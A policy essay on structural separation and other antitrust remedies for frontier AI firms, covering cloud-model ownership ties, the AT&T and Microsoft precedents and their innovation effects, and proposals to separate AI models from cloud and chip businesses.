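# Structural separation and antitrust remedies for frontier AI firms

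## What breaking up an AI firm would mean

Structural separation is a rule or order that bars one company from owning businesses at two linked levels of a supply chain. US lawmakers have used it to keep railroads out of coal mining and banks out of commerce. It might stop a company that rents out computing power from owning one that develops AI models. It is the most drastic of several antitrust remedies that lawmakers, regulators and campaigners have considered for AI firms. The milder ones regulate a firm's behaviour without restricting what it owns.

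The case for these remedies rests mainly on the power of a few very large companies, which own much of what AI developers need and much of what their customers use. People concerned with AI safety worry that reducing this power could also reduce the capacity of frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, to make those models safe. That work requires money, computing power, skilled staff, good security and some ability to coordinate with rivals. A remedy could reduce this capacity, leave it unchanged or even increase it, depending largely on which businesses it splits and how.

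### Who owns what

Most descriptions of the AI industry divide it into a "stack" of four levels: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, use ChatGPT as an example. The chatbot is an application that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI trained those models largely in Microsoft's cloud data centres, which used Nvidia's chips. The application level also includes the channels through which models reach people, such as phones, browsers and search engines.

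The four levels are a convention. Oxera's *AI, competition, and regulation* (2025), a briefing paper from an economics consultancy, uses three layers (inputs, modelling and deployment) and counts data and expertise among the inputs. It also warns that the boundaries are unclear, because developers go on adjusting models after release and because some businesses, such as platforms for managing models, fall between layers. Anyone drafting a separation rule has to decide where one layer ends and the next begins.

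In Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026), Asad Ramzanali lists what the three hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, own at each level. With their stakes in other firms added, and with Nvidia and the two leading independent developers alongside, the picture in late 2026 is roughly this:

| Company | Chips | Cloud (share of revenue) | Models | Applications and channels | Stakes in other AI firms |
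|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own | 13% | Gemini | Search, Android, Chrome, Maps | Anthropic, 13.4% |
| Microsoft | Designs some | 20% | Its own, plus OpenAI's under licence | Office, Outlook, GitHub | OpenAI, 27%; Anthropic |
| Amazon | Designs its own | 29% | Nova | Online shop, smart-home devices | Anthropic, 14.6% |
| Nvidia | Largest designer | Small service of its own | Nemotron | Hugging Face, if its purchase goes through | OpenAI, Anthropic, the cloud company CoreWeave |
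| OpenAI | Mostly rents | Mostly rents | GPT | ChatGPT, Codex | Application start-ups |
| Anthropic | Mostly rents | Mostly rents | Claude | Claude apps, Claude Code | |

Google is the most vertically integrated AI firm. It trains one of the strongest models on chips it designs, in data centres it owns, and uses that model in its dominant search engine. Microsoft and Amazon also operate at every level, but their own models are not among the leaders, and each has invested in a developer whose models are.

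Microsoft kept its 27% stake in OpenAI when the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Besides the stake, Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in Microsoft's accounts that OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

Anthropic's ties are even more complicated. It sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Lichtenberg (2026) reviewed the prospectus in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Amazon and Google together hold 28% of the company. Both also rent computing power to Anthropic, under contracts worth at least $231 billion over the coming decade, and both resell its Claude models while selling rival models of their own. Anthropic says its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our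 investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Yet neither Amazon nor Google can vote its shares in Anthropic, whose seven co-founders keep control through a single share of a special class. A law against owning both a cloud business and a model developer would therefore have to specify whether a non-voting stake of 14.6% counts as ownership. It also would not cover the contracts unless it addressed them separately. The contracts may matter more than the shares, because sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

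OpenAI and Anthropic also have a conflict of interest, because they sell both applications and access to the models on which competing applications are built. Outside developers buy this access through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on Claude, for example, is Anthropic's customer but also competes with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on API access in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

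### The harm and the remedies

Vertical integration means a company owns part or all of its supply chain, as Google does when it runs Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres. It is legal, and it is often efficient because the company avoids paying a supplier's margin and can design the parts to fit each other.

Antitrust lawyers see a danger of foreclosure, which means harming rivals by denying them an input or a route to customers, or by making either more expensive. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who gives the example of a dominant cloud provider that could favour its own AI products through lower prices or priority access to computing power.

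Something like foreclosure has already happened on a small scale. Windsurf was a start-up whose coding tool ran by default on an Anthropic model. When reports appeared in 2025 that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off its access. Anthropic's executives said they did not want to help their chief competitor, and Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code, to protect. A court might not call this foreclosure, since other companies sold models that could write code. Ramzanali and Rajan also accept that a supplier can have good reasons to turn a customer away, such as suspected crime. But the episode shows how a model developer can cut off a company that depends on its model, whereas most discussion of foreclosure in AI is about the hyperscalers.

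An authority could permanently remove such a conflict of interest through structural separation. Ramzanali's version in Issues in Science and Technology would forbid the hyperscalers to run both cloud infrastructure and the models and applications that depend on it. Divestiture forces one company to sell a business or shareholding; an order that Microsoft sell its 27% of OpenAI would be an example. The two often go together, but a divestiture is a single event, so without a continuing rule the company can build or buy its way back into the business.

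A conduct remedy regulates a firm's behaviour without changing its ownership. For example, a regulator could have banned Microsoft from holding exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's models, which Microsoft gave up by agreement in April 2026. An access remedy is a conduct remedy that makes a firm supply rivals with something they need. An order that Anthropic keep selling Claude to Windsurf would have been an example. Ramzanali and Rajan propose a non-discrimination rule for model developers, also called neutrality. A developer could not unreasonably vary price, speed or quality between similar customers, and would have to count its own applications as a customer.

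Conduct and access remedies need monitoring for as long as they last. If a start-up's requests to a model slow down, a regulator has to find out whether the servers were busy or the supplier was deliberately slowing a rival, and the supplier holds most of the evidence. A sale needs less monitoring afterwards but is much harder to undo if it was a mistake.

### Three legal routes

A government that wants one of these remedies needs a legal basis. It can bring a monopolisation case after harm has occurred, use merger control to stop a deal, or pass a law.

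A monopolisation case in the United States rests on section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890. The plaintiff must define a market, prove that the company has monopoly power in it, and prove that the company gained or kept that power by shutting rivals out. The law does not punish a monopoly won through a better product or good luck. If the plaintiff wins, the judge decides on the remedy separately and has to fit it to the violation, so a breakup is not automatic. The European Union and the United Kingdom have a similar offence, abuse of a dominant position, for which a somewhat smaller market share can be enough.

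Market share is a serious obstacle to a monopoly case in most of the AI stack. US courts seldom find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market. Amazon, the biggest cloud company, has 29%. Anthropic's 40% of API spending is closer, but OpenAI had about half of that market at the end of 2023 and lost its lead within two years, so a lead there does not look durable. Slater assumes a dominant cloud provider. A plaintiff can argue for a narrower market, and Google in search and Nvidia in AI chips are easier targets. But the links that worry people most, those between cloud companies and model developers, mostly involve companies that a US court would probably not call monopolists.

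Merger control requires less proof. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", without requiring proof of an existing monopoly or past misconduct. The agency must predict how the market with the deal would compare to the market without it, and in the United States it must persuade a court. Section 7 covers partial stakes as well as whole companies, but it exempts shares that a buyer holds solely for investment and does not use to reduce competition, which makes a non-voting stake like Amazon's harder to challenge.

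In Britain and the EU, the authority itself can prohibit a merger, and the companies can then appeal. The difficulty tends to be whether the authority may review the deal at all. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can review a deal that gives one company as little as "material influence" over another, the lowest level of control in UK merger law. In the EU, at least two of the companies must normally each have more than €250 million of turnover there, as Bologa explains. Even a very large purchase can therefore miss the ordinary threshold. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models, for $12.93 billion, but Hugging Face takes in only about $150 million a year. Merger control also does not cover what a company builds for itself, such as Amazon's Nova models.

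A legislature can require separation without proof of wrongdoing. It decides that owning two kinds of business together creates too great a conflict of interest, defines the businesses and companies covered, and sets a date by which they must separate. The railroad and banking rules worked this way. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes milder duties on the same basis, placing conduct and access obligations on very large platforms without a finding that any of them broke competition law. Sponsors need a majority and, in the United States, a law that can survive the constitutional challenges a forced sale would bring.

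Because a statute applies without that proof, it covers harmless combinations along with harmful ones. However, a legislature can weigh whatever it likes, and it could write into the rule an exception for security work or a duty to fund it. A judge in a monopolisation case has to repair damage to competition and can consider AI safety only so far as it bears on that.

### The shackled Leviathan

Whether one can restrain a powerful body without weakening it is an old question about states. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave an answer in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), which distinguishes three main kinds of state and calls them Leviathans, after Thomas Hobbes. The despotic Leviathan dominates society, as Robinson told Prospect magazine the state does in China. The absent Leviathan is dominated by society, as in Yemen or Lebanon. The shackled Leviathan falls between these two and is strong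 enough to act but held to account by its society.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people without a state are not free, because they keep violence down through restrictive customs, the "cage of norms". It takes a state to break the cage, but that state will stifle liberty unless social groups can check it, so state and society have to grow stronger together. They call this race the Red Queen effect, and the "narrow corridor", according to MIT News, is the space in which the race stays balanced. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists the control of monopolies, along with public services and health care, among the tasks a state takes on as it moves up the corridor.

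Acemoglu and Robinson (2023), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, formally model the race between elites and citizens. Elites invest in state capacity because it is productive and helps them control everyone else. Citizens invest in their ability to act together. If society starts far ahead, elites gain little by building a state, and it stays weak. If elites start far ahead, citizens have little reason to keep up, and the state turns despotic. When the two start close together, each has to keep investing or fall behind, and both end up strong. An earlier version of the theory, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, concludes that states in constant competition with civil society develop more capacity than either weak or despotic ones. If so, accountability need not reduce capability.

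Historical support for this is hard to measure. The book describes countries moving across a map of state power and social power but plots none of them. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had language models score twelve countries decade by decade, and most landed where the book would put them. But for most of the countries, changes in the state power scores showed almost no correlation with changes in an expert index. Songhori attributes this to a poorly matched index, which may be right, but it leaves the state power scores with little outside support.

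Acemoglu and Robinson wrote about states, so applying their idea to companies is an analogy. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) comes closest to making it. The paper considers how artificial general intelligence would affect the corridor, and one danger it describes is an absent Leviathan, a state that loses power relative to private actors who have such systems. The Leviathan in that paper is still the state, not a company. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies checks and balances to enterprises, as well as to the state, the people and AI systems themselves, but it builds mainly on constitutional ideas about the separation of powers.

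Applied to firms, the analogy suggests asking whether a remedy makes a capable firm accountable or makes it less capable. A neutrality rule for Google's cloud seems to do the former, and an order to sell the cloud the latter. But a firm's capability is not good in the way that a state's ability to keep order is. The computing power that supports safety research also trains more dangerous models, so some loss of capability might be welcome. Ownership is also a poor guide to capability. Anthropic reached the frontier while renting nearly all its chips and data centres from other companies. It also had help from Amazon and Google's money, roughly $51 billion by the time of the share sale on Lichtenberg's figures. A separation rule that treated non-voting stakes as ownership would have kept that money out.

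## The AT&T and Microsoft cases as precedents

AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system until 1984, is the only monopolist that US courts have broken up under section 2 of the Sherman Act in the past century. In 2000 a judge ordered a breakup of Microsoft, but an appeals court overturned the order. AT&T is the more informative case because economists have measured what happened to innovation after both a 1956 conduct remedy and the breakup.

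AT&T's Bell System was vertically integrated. Its local companies provided more than 85% of local telephone service, its long-distance arm had a similar share, and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made 82% of the country's telephone equipment. Its research subsidiary, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell. A rival that made telephones or carried long-distance calls could reach most customers only through Bell's local lines. Even after regulators opened the network to other companies' telephones in 1968, AT&T required a protective device between those telephones and its lines, according to the Federal Judicial Center.

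### The 1956 decree

The Justice Department first tried to separate Western Electric from AT&T in a suit filed in 1949. It settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, that let AT&T keep Western Electric. The decree required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge and its later ones at reasonable royalties, and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

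Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied what other companies did with the 7,820 patents that became free, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force. They counted citations, because an inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it even when the licence is free. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the suit with 70,180 control patents from the same year and technology class that had the same number of earlier citations.

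Other companies cited the Bell patents and the controls at the same rate until 1954, the year Bell proposed compulsory licensing. From 1955 to 1960 they cited the Bell patents 17% more than the controls would predict, or about 13.5 times a year per hundred patents instead of 11.5. Young, small firms and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. The American Economic Association's summary of the published study, *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), puts the value of the extra patents at up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes nobody would have made these inventions without the decree.

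General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licences from Bell, and a fourth company, ITT, shared a patent pool with it. The decree gave these four nothing new, and their citations of Bell's patents did not rise. This makes it less likely that Bell's technologies were simply becoming more popular at the time.

Almost all of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Companies could now make telephone equipment to Bell's designs, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing without a structural remedy did not end foreclosure. Licensing worked in industries such as electronics, where Bell did not compete and the decree barred it from entering. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the suit with getting the independent semiconductor industry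 started.

Bell Labs kept growing after the decree, from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. AT&T had little reason to cut research, because regulators set its prices to give it a fair return. But Bell moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it still had.

### The breakup and the patent record

Rivals kept complaining, and the Justice Department sued again in 1974. AT&T settled in January 1982, during the trial. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional companies, the "Baby Bells". The local companies held about $115 billion in assets, or three-quarters of the Bell System's total, according to American Heritage's *Breaking Connection*. AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs.

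The AT&T settlement combined several kinds of remedy. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies (divestiture). Those companies, the Baby Bells, could not make telephone equipment (structural separation) and had to give all long-distance carriers equal access to their lines (an access remedy). Studies of what followed therefore measure the combined effect of these remedies, and nobody can say how much of it came from the change of ownership.

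Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared 232 groups of technologies in which Bell had been active before the suit with 6,144 neighbouring groups in which it had not. Patenting by US inventors followed the same trend in both until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, patenting in Bell's fields was 19% higher than the trend in the neighbouring groups would imply (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). This amounts to about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all US patents. The new patents also covered a wider range of technologies.

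Other companies produced the increase, and firms with earlier patents accounted for 63% of it. The Baby Bells could now buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of the local companies' purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

Bell's successor companies filed about 107 (24%) fewer patents a year than expected, although they filed more of the highly cited kind. This result is less solid than the main one. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated what an intact Bell would have filed from a weighted mix of other companies, and IBM makes up half of the mix for total patents. The government dropped its attempt to break up IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, so IBM's patenting after 1982 may be a poor guide to what an intact Bell would have filed.

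The overall increase in patenting may have other causes. A new federal court for patent appeals opened in 1982, which may have made patents more attractive, and software patents had arrived the year before. But research spending by telecommunications companies outside the Bell group also rose, from 4% to about 6% of sales in 1983. Without software and data patents, the increase is still 16%.

Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar 15% increase in oil technologies after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. I would give this finding little weight on its own, because they had to identify oil technologies from patents filed two decades later, which could favour fields that happened to grow.

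The economists Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston have argued that further regulation of AT&T would have been enough. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that regulators had already tried conduct remedies for decades, and that the breakup produced gains beyond what those remedies had achieved. But they also wrote in the ProMarket article *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) that a breakup makes sense only if the benefits are substantial and a less costly remedy cannot deliver them.

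A patent shows that somebody disclosed a new and useful invention, but not whether the invention sold, worked reliably or made customers better off. Patent counts also miss inventions that a company hides. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, and AT&T kept it secret because it feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded.

Patents also capture little basic science, which researchers mostly publish in journals. The data for the breakup study end in 1990, too early to show what harm a cut in long-term research would do. And more American inventions did not mean a stronger American industry. The United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 but a $2.6 billion deficit by 1988, according to a report to Congress that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote.

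### Bell Labs after 1984

Before the breakup, Bell Labs relied on what amounted to a tax on telephone customers. The local companies paid Bell Labs a share of their revenue and, with state regulators' approval, passed the charge on to customers in their bills. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) credits this stable funding with nearly six decades of research on everything from basic physics to large computer networks. The breakup ended the local companies' payments and exposed AT&T to serious competition in long-distance calls.

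At first Bell Labs seemed to do well. AT&T's research and development budget rose from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, according to a magazine report that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote. They also count four Nobel Prizes for work done at the Labs between 1982 and 1990. But people hired and funded under the old system did much of that work.

The later figures differ depending on what one counts:

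| | Around 1980 | Late 1990s | 2001 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at all former Bell companies | 1,200 | 1,920 | 1,570 | |
| Physical scientists in basic research at Bell Labs | 300–400 | About 110 | About 60 | A few |

The first row comes from the National Research Council. The second comes from Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001), except for the last figure, which comes from Feder's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008). Total research and development spending by the former Bell companies rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. US consumer prices roughly doubled over those years, so real spending hardly changed, unless the figures are already adjusted for inflation.

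There was no general collapse in research before 2001, but its purpose changed. Insiders and outsiders told the National Research Council that 80 to 90% of research at the former Bell laboratories had become short-term. The council could not check this against internal records, which the companies kept private or had not preserved. It found that industry's share of papers in a leading communications journal fell from about 70% in 1970 to 7% in 2003, though some companies may have switched from publishing papers to filing patents.

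According to the council, competition would have this effect because a telephone company that pays for basic research improves the equipment every supplier can offer, so its rivals benefit without paying. A monopoly with captive customers could ignore that problem. The same problem may apply to AI safety research whose results any developer can use.

The breakup does not account for all of Bell Labs' decline. Physics Today also lists a market squeeze in the early 1990s, AT&T's 1996 spin-off of its equipment business as Lucent, and the telecommunications crash that began in 2000. IBM, Xerox and General Electric also cut back their laboratories, though no court had broken them up. The breakup removed the funding that had protected long-term research at Bell Labs, but the decline took more than twenty years, and no study has separated its causes.

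In 2008 management told Feder that about 20% of the Labs' 850 staff still did undirected research, mostly in fields closer to the business, such as networking and wireless.

### The Defense Department's objection

The Defense Department twice opposed breaking up AT&T. In the 1950s the department relied on Bell Labs for military research, and Bell also ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The department's lobbying largely explains why the 1956 decree left AT&T intact, although Judge Stanley Barnes said he thought it was enough to confine Bell to a regulated industry.

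In a 1981 study opposing the second breakup, the department argued that national defence needed one company to plan, design and operate the network nationwide. *Learning to Live with Divestiture*, a paper in the department's technical archive, puts AT&T's share of US telecommunications at roughly 80% and describes the company as the end-to-end manager of emergency communications.

In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* (1981), the trial judge, Harold Greene, examined how the department had written the study. Its staff had met AT&T employees at least three times and taken a boxful of material from them. They relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts, which nobody at the responsible agency had the skills to check. AT&T was also the only private company allowed to review the draft. Greene admitted the study as evidence because the department had sincerely held these views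 since the 1950s, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study.

His ruling is relevant to AI because the companies that would lose from a breakup often know the most about its technical risks. A security agency without its own experts may end up repeating what those companies tell it.

The settlement nevertheless addressed part of the department's concern. It required the Baby Bells to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies through a central organisation. They used Bellcore, a research company they jointly owned. In 1984 the government also opened a national coordinating centre where staff from competing carriers worked alongside officials.

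The network has since had several serious failures. In January 1990 a software fault spread through AT&T's long-distance switches and blocked about half of its calls for nine hours. In the summer of 1991, faulty software from a single supplier cut off local service to millions of people in Washington, Los Angeles, Pittsburgh and other cities. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 badly damaged a large telephone exchange beside the World Trade Center, carriers coordinated repairs through the national centre, and the New York Stock Exchange reopened six days later.

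The 1990 failure is weak evidence against the breakup, because it happened inside one company's network. The 1991 failures are slightly stronger evidence, because several Baby Bells had bought the same software from an outside supplier, which the breakup had made easier. But nobody knows whether an intact Bell System would have avoided the 1991 failures.

The ability to coordinate in an emergency seems to have survived the breakup, but unified control of the network did not. The National Research Council points out that after 1984 no single organisation was fully responsible for designing the network or running it from end to end. The case also shows that a breakup can include a security duty, though AT&T had agreed to these terms, and a judge might find it harder to impose them on an unwilling company.

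### Microsoft

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. Its Windows operating system ran on more than 90% of personal computers, and most software ran only on Windows. Netscape's web browser threatened this position because developers might one day write programs for the browser that would work on any computer. Microsoft responded by building its own browser into Windows and pressing computer makers and internet providers not to promote Netscape's.

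In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for everything else, including the Office programs and the browser. A separate Office company would have had good reason to sell its programs for rival operating systems, which would have weakened Windows.

The order never took effect. In June 2001 an appeals court upheld the main finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but threw out the breakup order because Jackson had issued it without a hearing on the remedy and had not adequately explained it. The court also removed him from the case because he had talked privately to reporters about it. It wanted stronger proof that Microsoft's conduct had caused its monopoly before any judge ordered a breakup, a test that later became important in the Google cases.

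The Justice Department stopped seeking a breakup of Microsoft in September 2001 and settled with the company that November. A new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved the settlement in 2002, with modest changes, and rejected most of the stricter terms that some states wanted. An appeals court upheld her decision in 2004.

The decree barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for promoting rival software. Microsoft had to let them hide its browser and install others, and it had to offer the largest makers uniform licence terms. It also had to disclose the technical details that rival programs needed to work with Windows, and to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with Microsoft's servers. A committee of technical experts monitored compliance. The decree was due to end in 2007, but Microsoft took so long to document the protocols properly that the court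 extended it until 2011.

The decree became a model for later conduct remedies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in the Google search case, lists the 2002 and 2004 Microsoft rulings among the authorities it chiefly relies on.

Whether the decree helped later entrants is still in dispute. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that the case made Microsoft too cautious to crush Google and other young web companies as it had crushed Netscape. Most people reached Google through Microsoft's browser, so Microsoft could have steered them elsewhere. The decree directly helped Google at least once. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's own tool for searching a computer's files, and Microsoft agreed to changes under pressure from the decree's enforcers.

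Sceptics reply that the decree did nothing for the market at the centre of the case. Netscape never recovered, and Microsoft's browser share peaked at around 95% after the decree took effect. It began to fall when Firefox, a free and better browser, appeared in 2004. Google was already a popular search engine before the decree. Microsoft was also fighting a separate case in Europe, which makes its caution harder to attribute to any one order.

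Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, has said that the lawsuit distracted the company so much that it lost the market for phone software to Google's Android. If he is right, the years of litigation may have helped entrants more than the remedy did. I know of no study of the decree with a control group as good as those in the AT&T studies. The record supports, at most, the conclusion that the decree stopped some retaliation and perhaps some self-preference.

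### How far the comparison with AI holds

AT&T's local network was an unusually clear bottleneck. Rivals could not realistically duplicate its physical lines, and the technology changed slowly enough for a court to draw a boundary around the network. Watzinger and Schnitzer leave open whether the case can serve as a model for today's technology companies. They say the answer depends on whether a company controls a comparable facility, whether it uses that facility to exclude rivals, and whether other firms are ready to enter once the exclusion ends.

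Many AI firms are plainly ready to innovate, but a breakup might release less suppressed innovation than AT&T's did in 1984. AT&T had kept most rivals out of its markets, whereas several developers already compete at the frontier of AI. A model developer can also rent computing power from several cloud companies, and Anthropic uses more than one. Watzinger and Schnitzer count faster innovation as a benefit, but many people concerned with AI safety think the field is moving too fast.

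The Bell Labs comparison is also imperfect. Regulators let AT&T charge its customers for research, and no AI developer has such an arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their research with sales and investors' money while competing with each other. Google is closer to the old AT&T because it funds its AI work partly with profits from its search business, which a court has found to be an illegal monopoly.

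Courts are also slow. Ten years passed between the second AT&T suit and the breakup, and more than four between the Microsoft suit and the final decree. ChatGPT is four years old, and OpenAI lost its lead in sales of model access to businesses within two years. A judge who started work on an AI breakup today might finish with an order that no longer fits the industry. The boundaries set by the AT&T breakup did not last either. By 2005 one of the Baby Bells had merged with AT&T and taken its name.

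## Proposals to separate AI models from cloud and chips

Most advocates of separating AI models from cloud computing prefer a statute to another case like AT&T's, because a statute can take effect without proof of harm or monopoly. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) adds that waiting gives AI companies time to entrench themselves in politics as well as in the economy.

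A policy centre at Vanderbilt University has published a draft bill with definitions, a deadline and penalties. The other proposals mostly name the businesses that a government should split, without drafting the legislation.

### Railroads, banks and platforms

The railroad model is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that Congress wanted railroads to serve all shippers equally instead of favouring their own businesses. But in 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, provided the company was a genuinely separate business. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI has to decide whether it should cover shareholdings such as Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic.

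*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali 2025) traces the banking model of separation back to the Bank of England's charter of 1694. American national banks have had to keep to "the business of banking" since 1863. Congress separated ordinary banks from securities firms in 1933, and in 1956 it barred companies that own banks from owning most other kinds of business. One reason is that a bank that owned a steel mill might refuse to lend to other steel mills. A cloud company that owns a model developer could similarly refuse to provide computing power to other developers.

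Banking law deals with partial ownership more precisely than the Hepburn Act did. It treats owning 25% of a company's voting shares as control, and it generally lets a bank's parent hold no more than 5% of the voting shares of a non-financial business. The Federal Reserve, which enforces these limits, can also find control on other grounds. In 1999, however, Congress repealed another of banking law's separation rules, the ban on common ownership of banks and securities firms.

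Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued in a 2019 law review article that Congress should revive separation for digital platforms. Ramzanali lists Khan's six justifications:

- It removes conflicts of interest.
- It stops a company from using profits in one market to extend its dominance into another.
- It makes the system more resilient.
- It promotes diversity.
- It prevents excessive concentrations of power.
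- It is easy to administer, since a regulator mainly has to find out what a company owns.

The second justification is awkward to apply to AI because it counts against Google funding Gemini from its search profits, but also against Amazon and Google funding Anthropic, which competes with both.

### What each proposal would split

Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it. They want cloud companies to sell computing power much as utilities sell electricity, to anyone and for any use. If regulators decide that cloud companies work better with chips of their own design, the cloud and chip businesses could stay together but would both be separated from models and applications. Narechania and Sitaraman would also add a non-discrimination rule, because an independent cloud company could still turn customers away or charge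 some of them prohibitive prices. In their discussion of separation, they set no threshold for minority stakes and do not say who would enforce the rules.

Von Thun and Hanley (2024) wrote *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, with support from the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the maker of the Firefox browser. They suggest three possible separations: cloud computing from AI services, models from operating systems, and chips from cloud computing. The second would stop the owner of Android or Windows from reserving the best features for its own model.

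Splitting chips from cloud computing could backfire. Von Thun and Hanley themselves put Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC at 80–95% of the market for designing and making the most advanced chips. The main alternatives to Nvidia's designs come from the cloud companies. Von Thun and Hanley think these alternatives are of little help to other companies, but Anthropic uses chips that Amazon designed. If Amazon and Google had to give up chip design, Nvidia might face less competition, at least until the new owners were established.

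Von Thun and Hanley would rely largely on existing competition authorities, which could seek separation as a remedy after proving an abuse. They would address minority stakes through merger law. EU merger law covers a stake that gives "decisive influence", which usually requires at least half the votes. They suggest lowering this threshold to something like Britain's "material influence".

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* contains the longest list of proposals. AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, suggests that US policymakers could keep cloud companies out of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications. Policymakers could also make the largest technology companies sell their cloud businesses, or keep model developers out of other AI markets. They could bar chip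 designers from investing in AI developers, which would cover Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and bar the largest technology companies from owning energy companies and data centres. AI Now presents these as options and does not set thresholds or name an agency.

Ramzanali's draft bill would bar anyone who sells cloud infrastructure or platforms from owning a business in AI models, AI applications or online software. It is the only one of the four proposals that a legislator could introduce more or less as written.

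| Proposal | Levels split | Companies affected | Minority stakes | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Cloud from models and applications | Cloud companies | No rule | Not named |
| Von Thun and Hanley | Cloud from AI services; models from operating systems; chips from cloud | Large technology companies | Left to merger law, with a lower EU threshold | Competition authorities |
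| AI Now Institute | Several options, including cloud from models | Cloud companies, model developers, chip designers | Possible ban on chip designers' investments | Not named |
| Ramzanali | Cloud from models, AI applications and online software | Anyone selling cloud infrastructure or platforms | Count at 25%, or below that if they bring influence or sensitive information | FTC, Justice Department, states and injured parties |

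### The Vanderbilt draft applied to today's companies

Ramzanali's draft uses standard government definitions of three kinds of cloud service. Infrastructure is raw computing power and storage. Platforms are tools that customers use to run their own programs on the provider's machines. Software as a service is a finished program that people use online, such as web-based email. The draft keeps infrastructure and platforms together because the boundary between them is blurred, and separates both from software as a service and from AI.

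Companies would have 12 months to comply, whereas AT&T had almost two years to carry out a breakup whose terms it had already accepted. The separated companies could not share directors, staff or contractors. The rules would apply to any company that sells infrastructure or platforms, whatever its size, because Ramzanali thinks small businesses do not meaningfully participate in this market. Injured parties could sue for three times their losses.

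Amazon would have to divest its cloud business because it also sells the AI assistant Alexa. Microsoft could not keep both its cloud business and Office. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI would count as control, because the threshold is 25% of a company's shares, profits or assets, or the power to name a quarter of its directors. Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic and Google's 13.4% stake fall below that threshold, but they would still count as a "beneficial interest" if they gave the owner access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect Anthropic's strategy. Non-voting shares make influence less likely, but a court would have to examine what information Amazon and Google receive.

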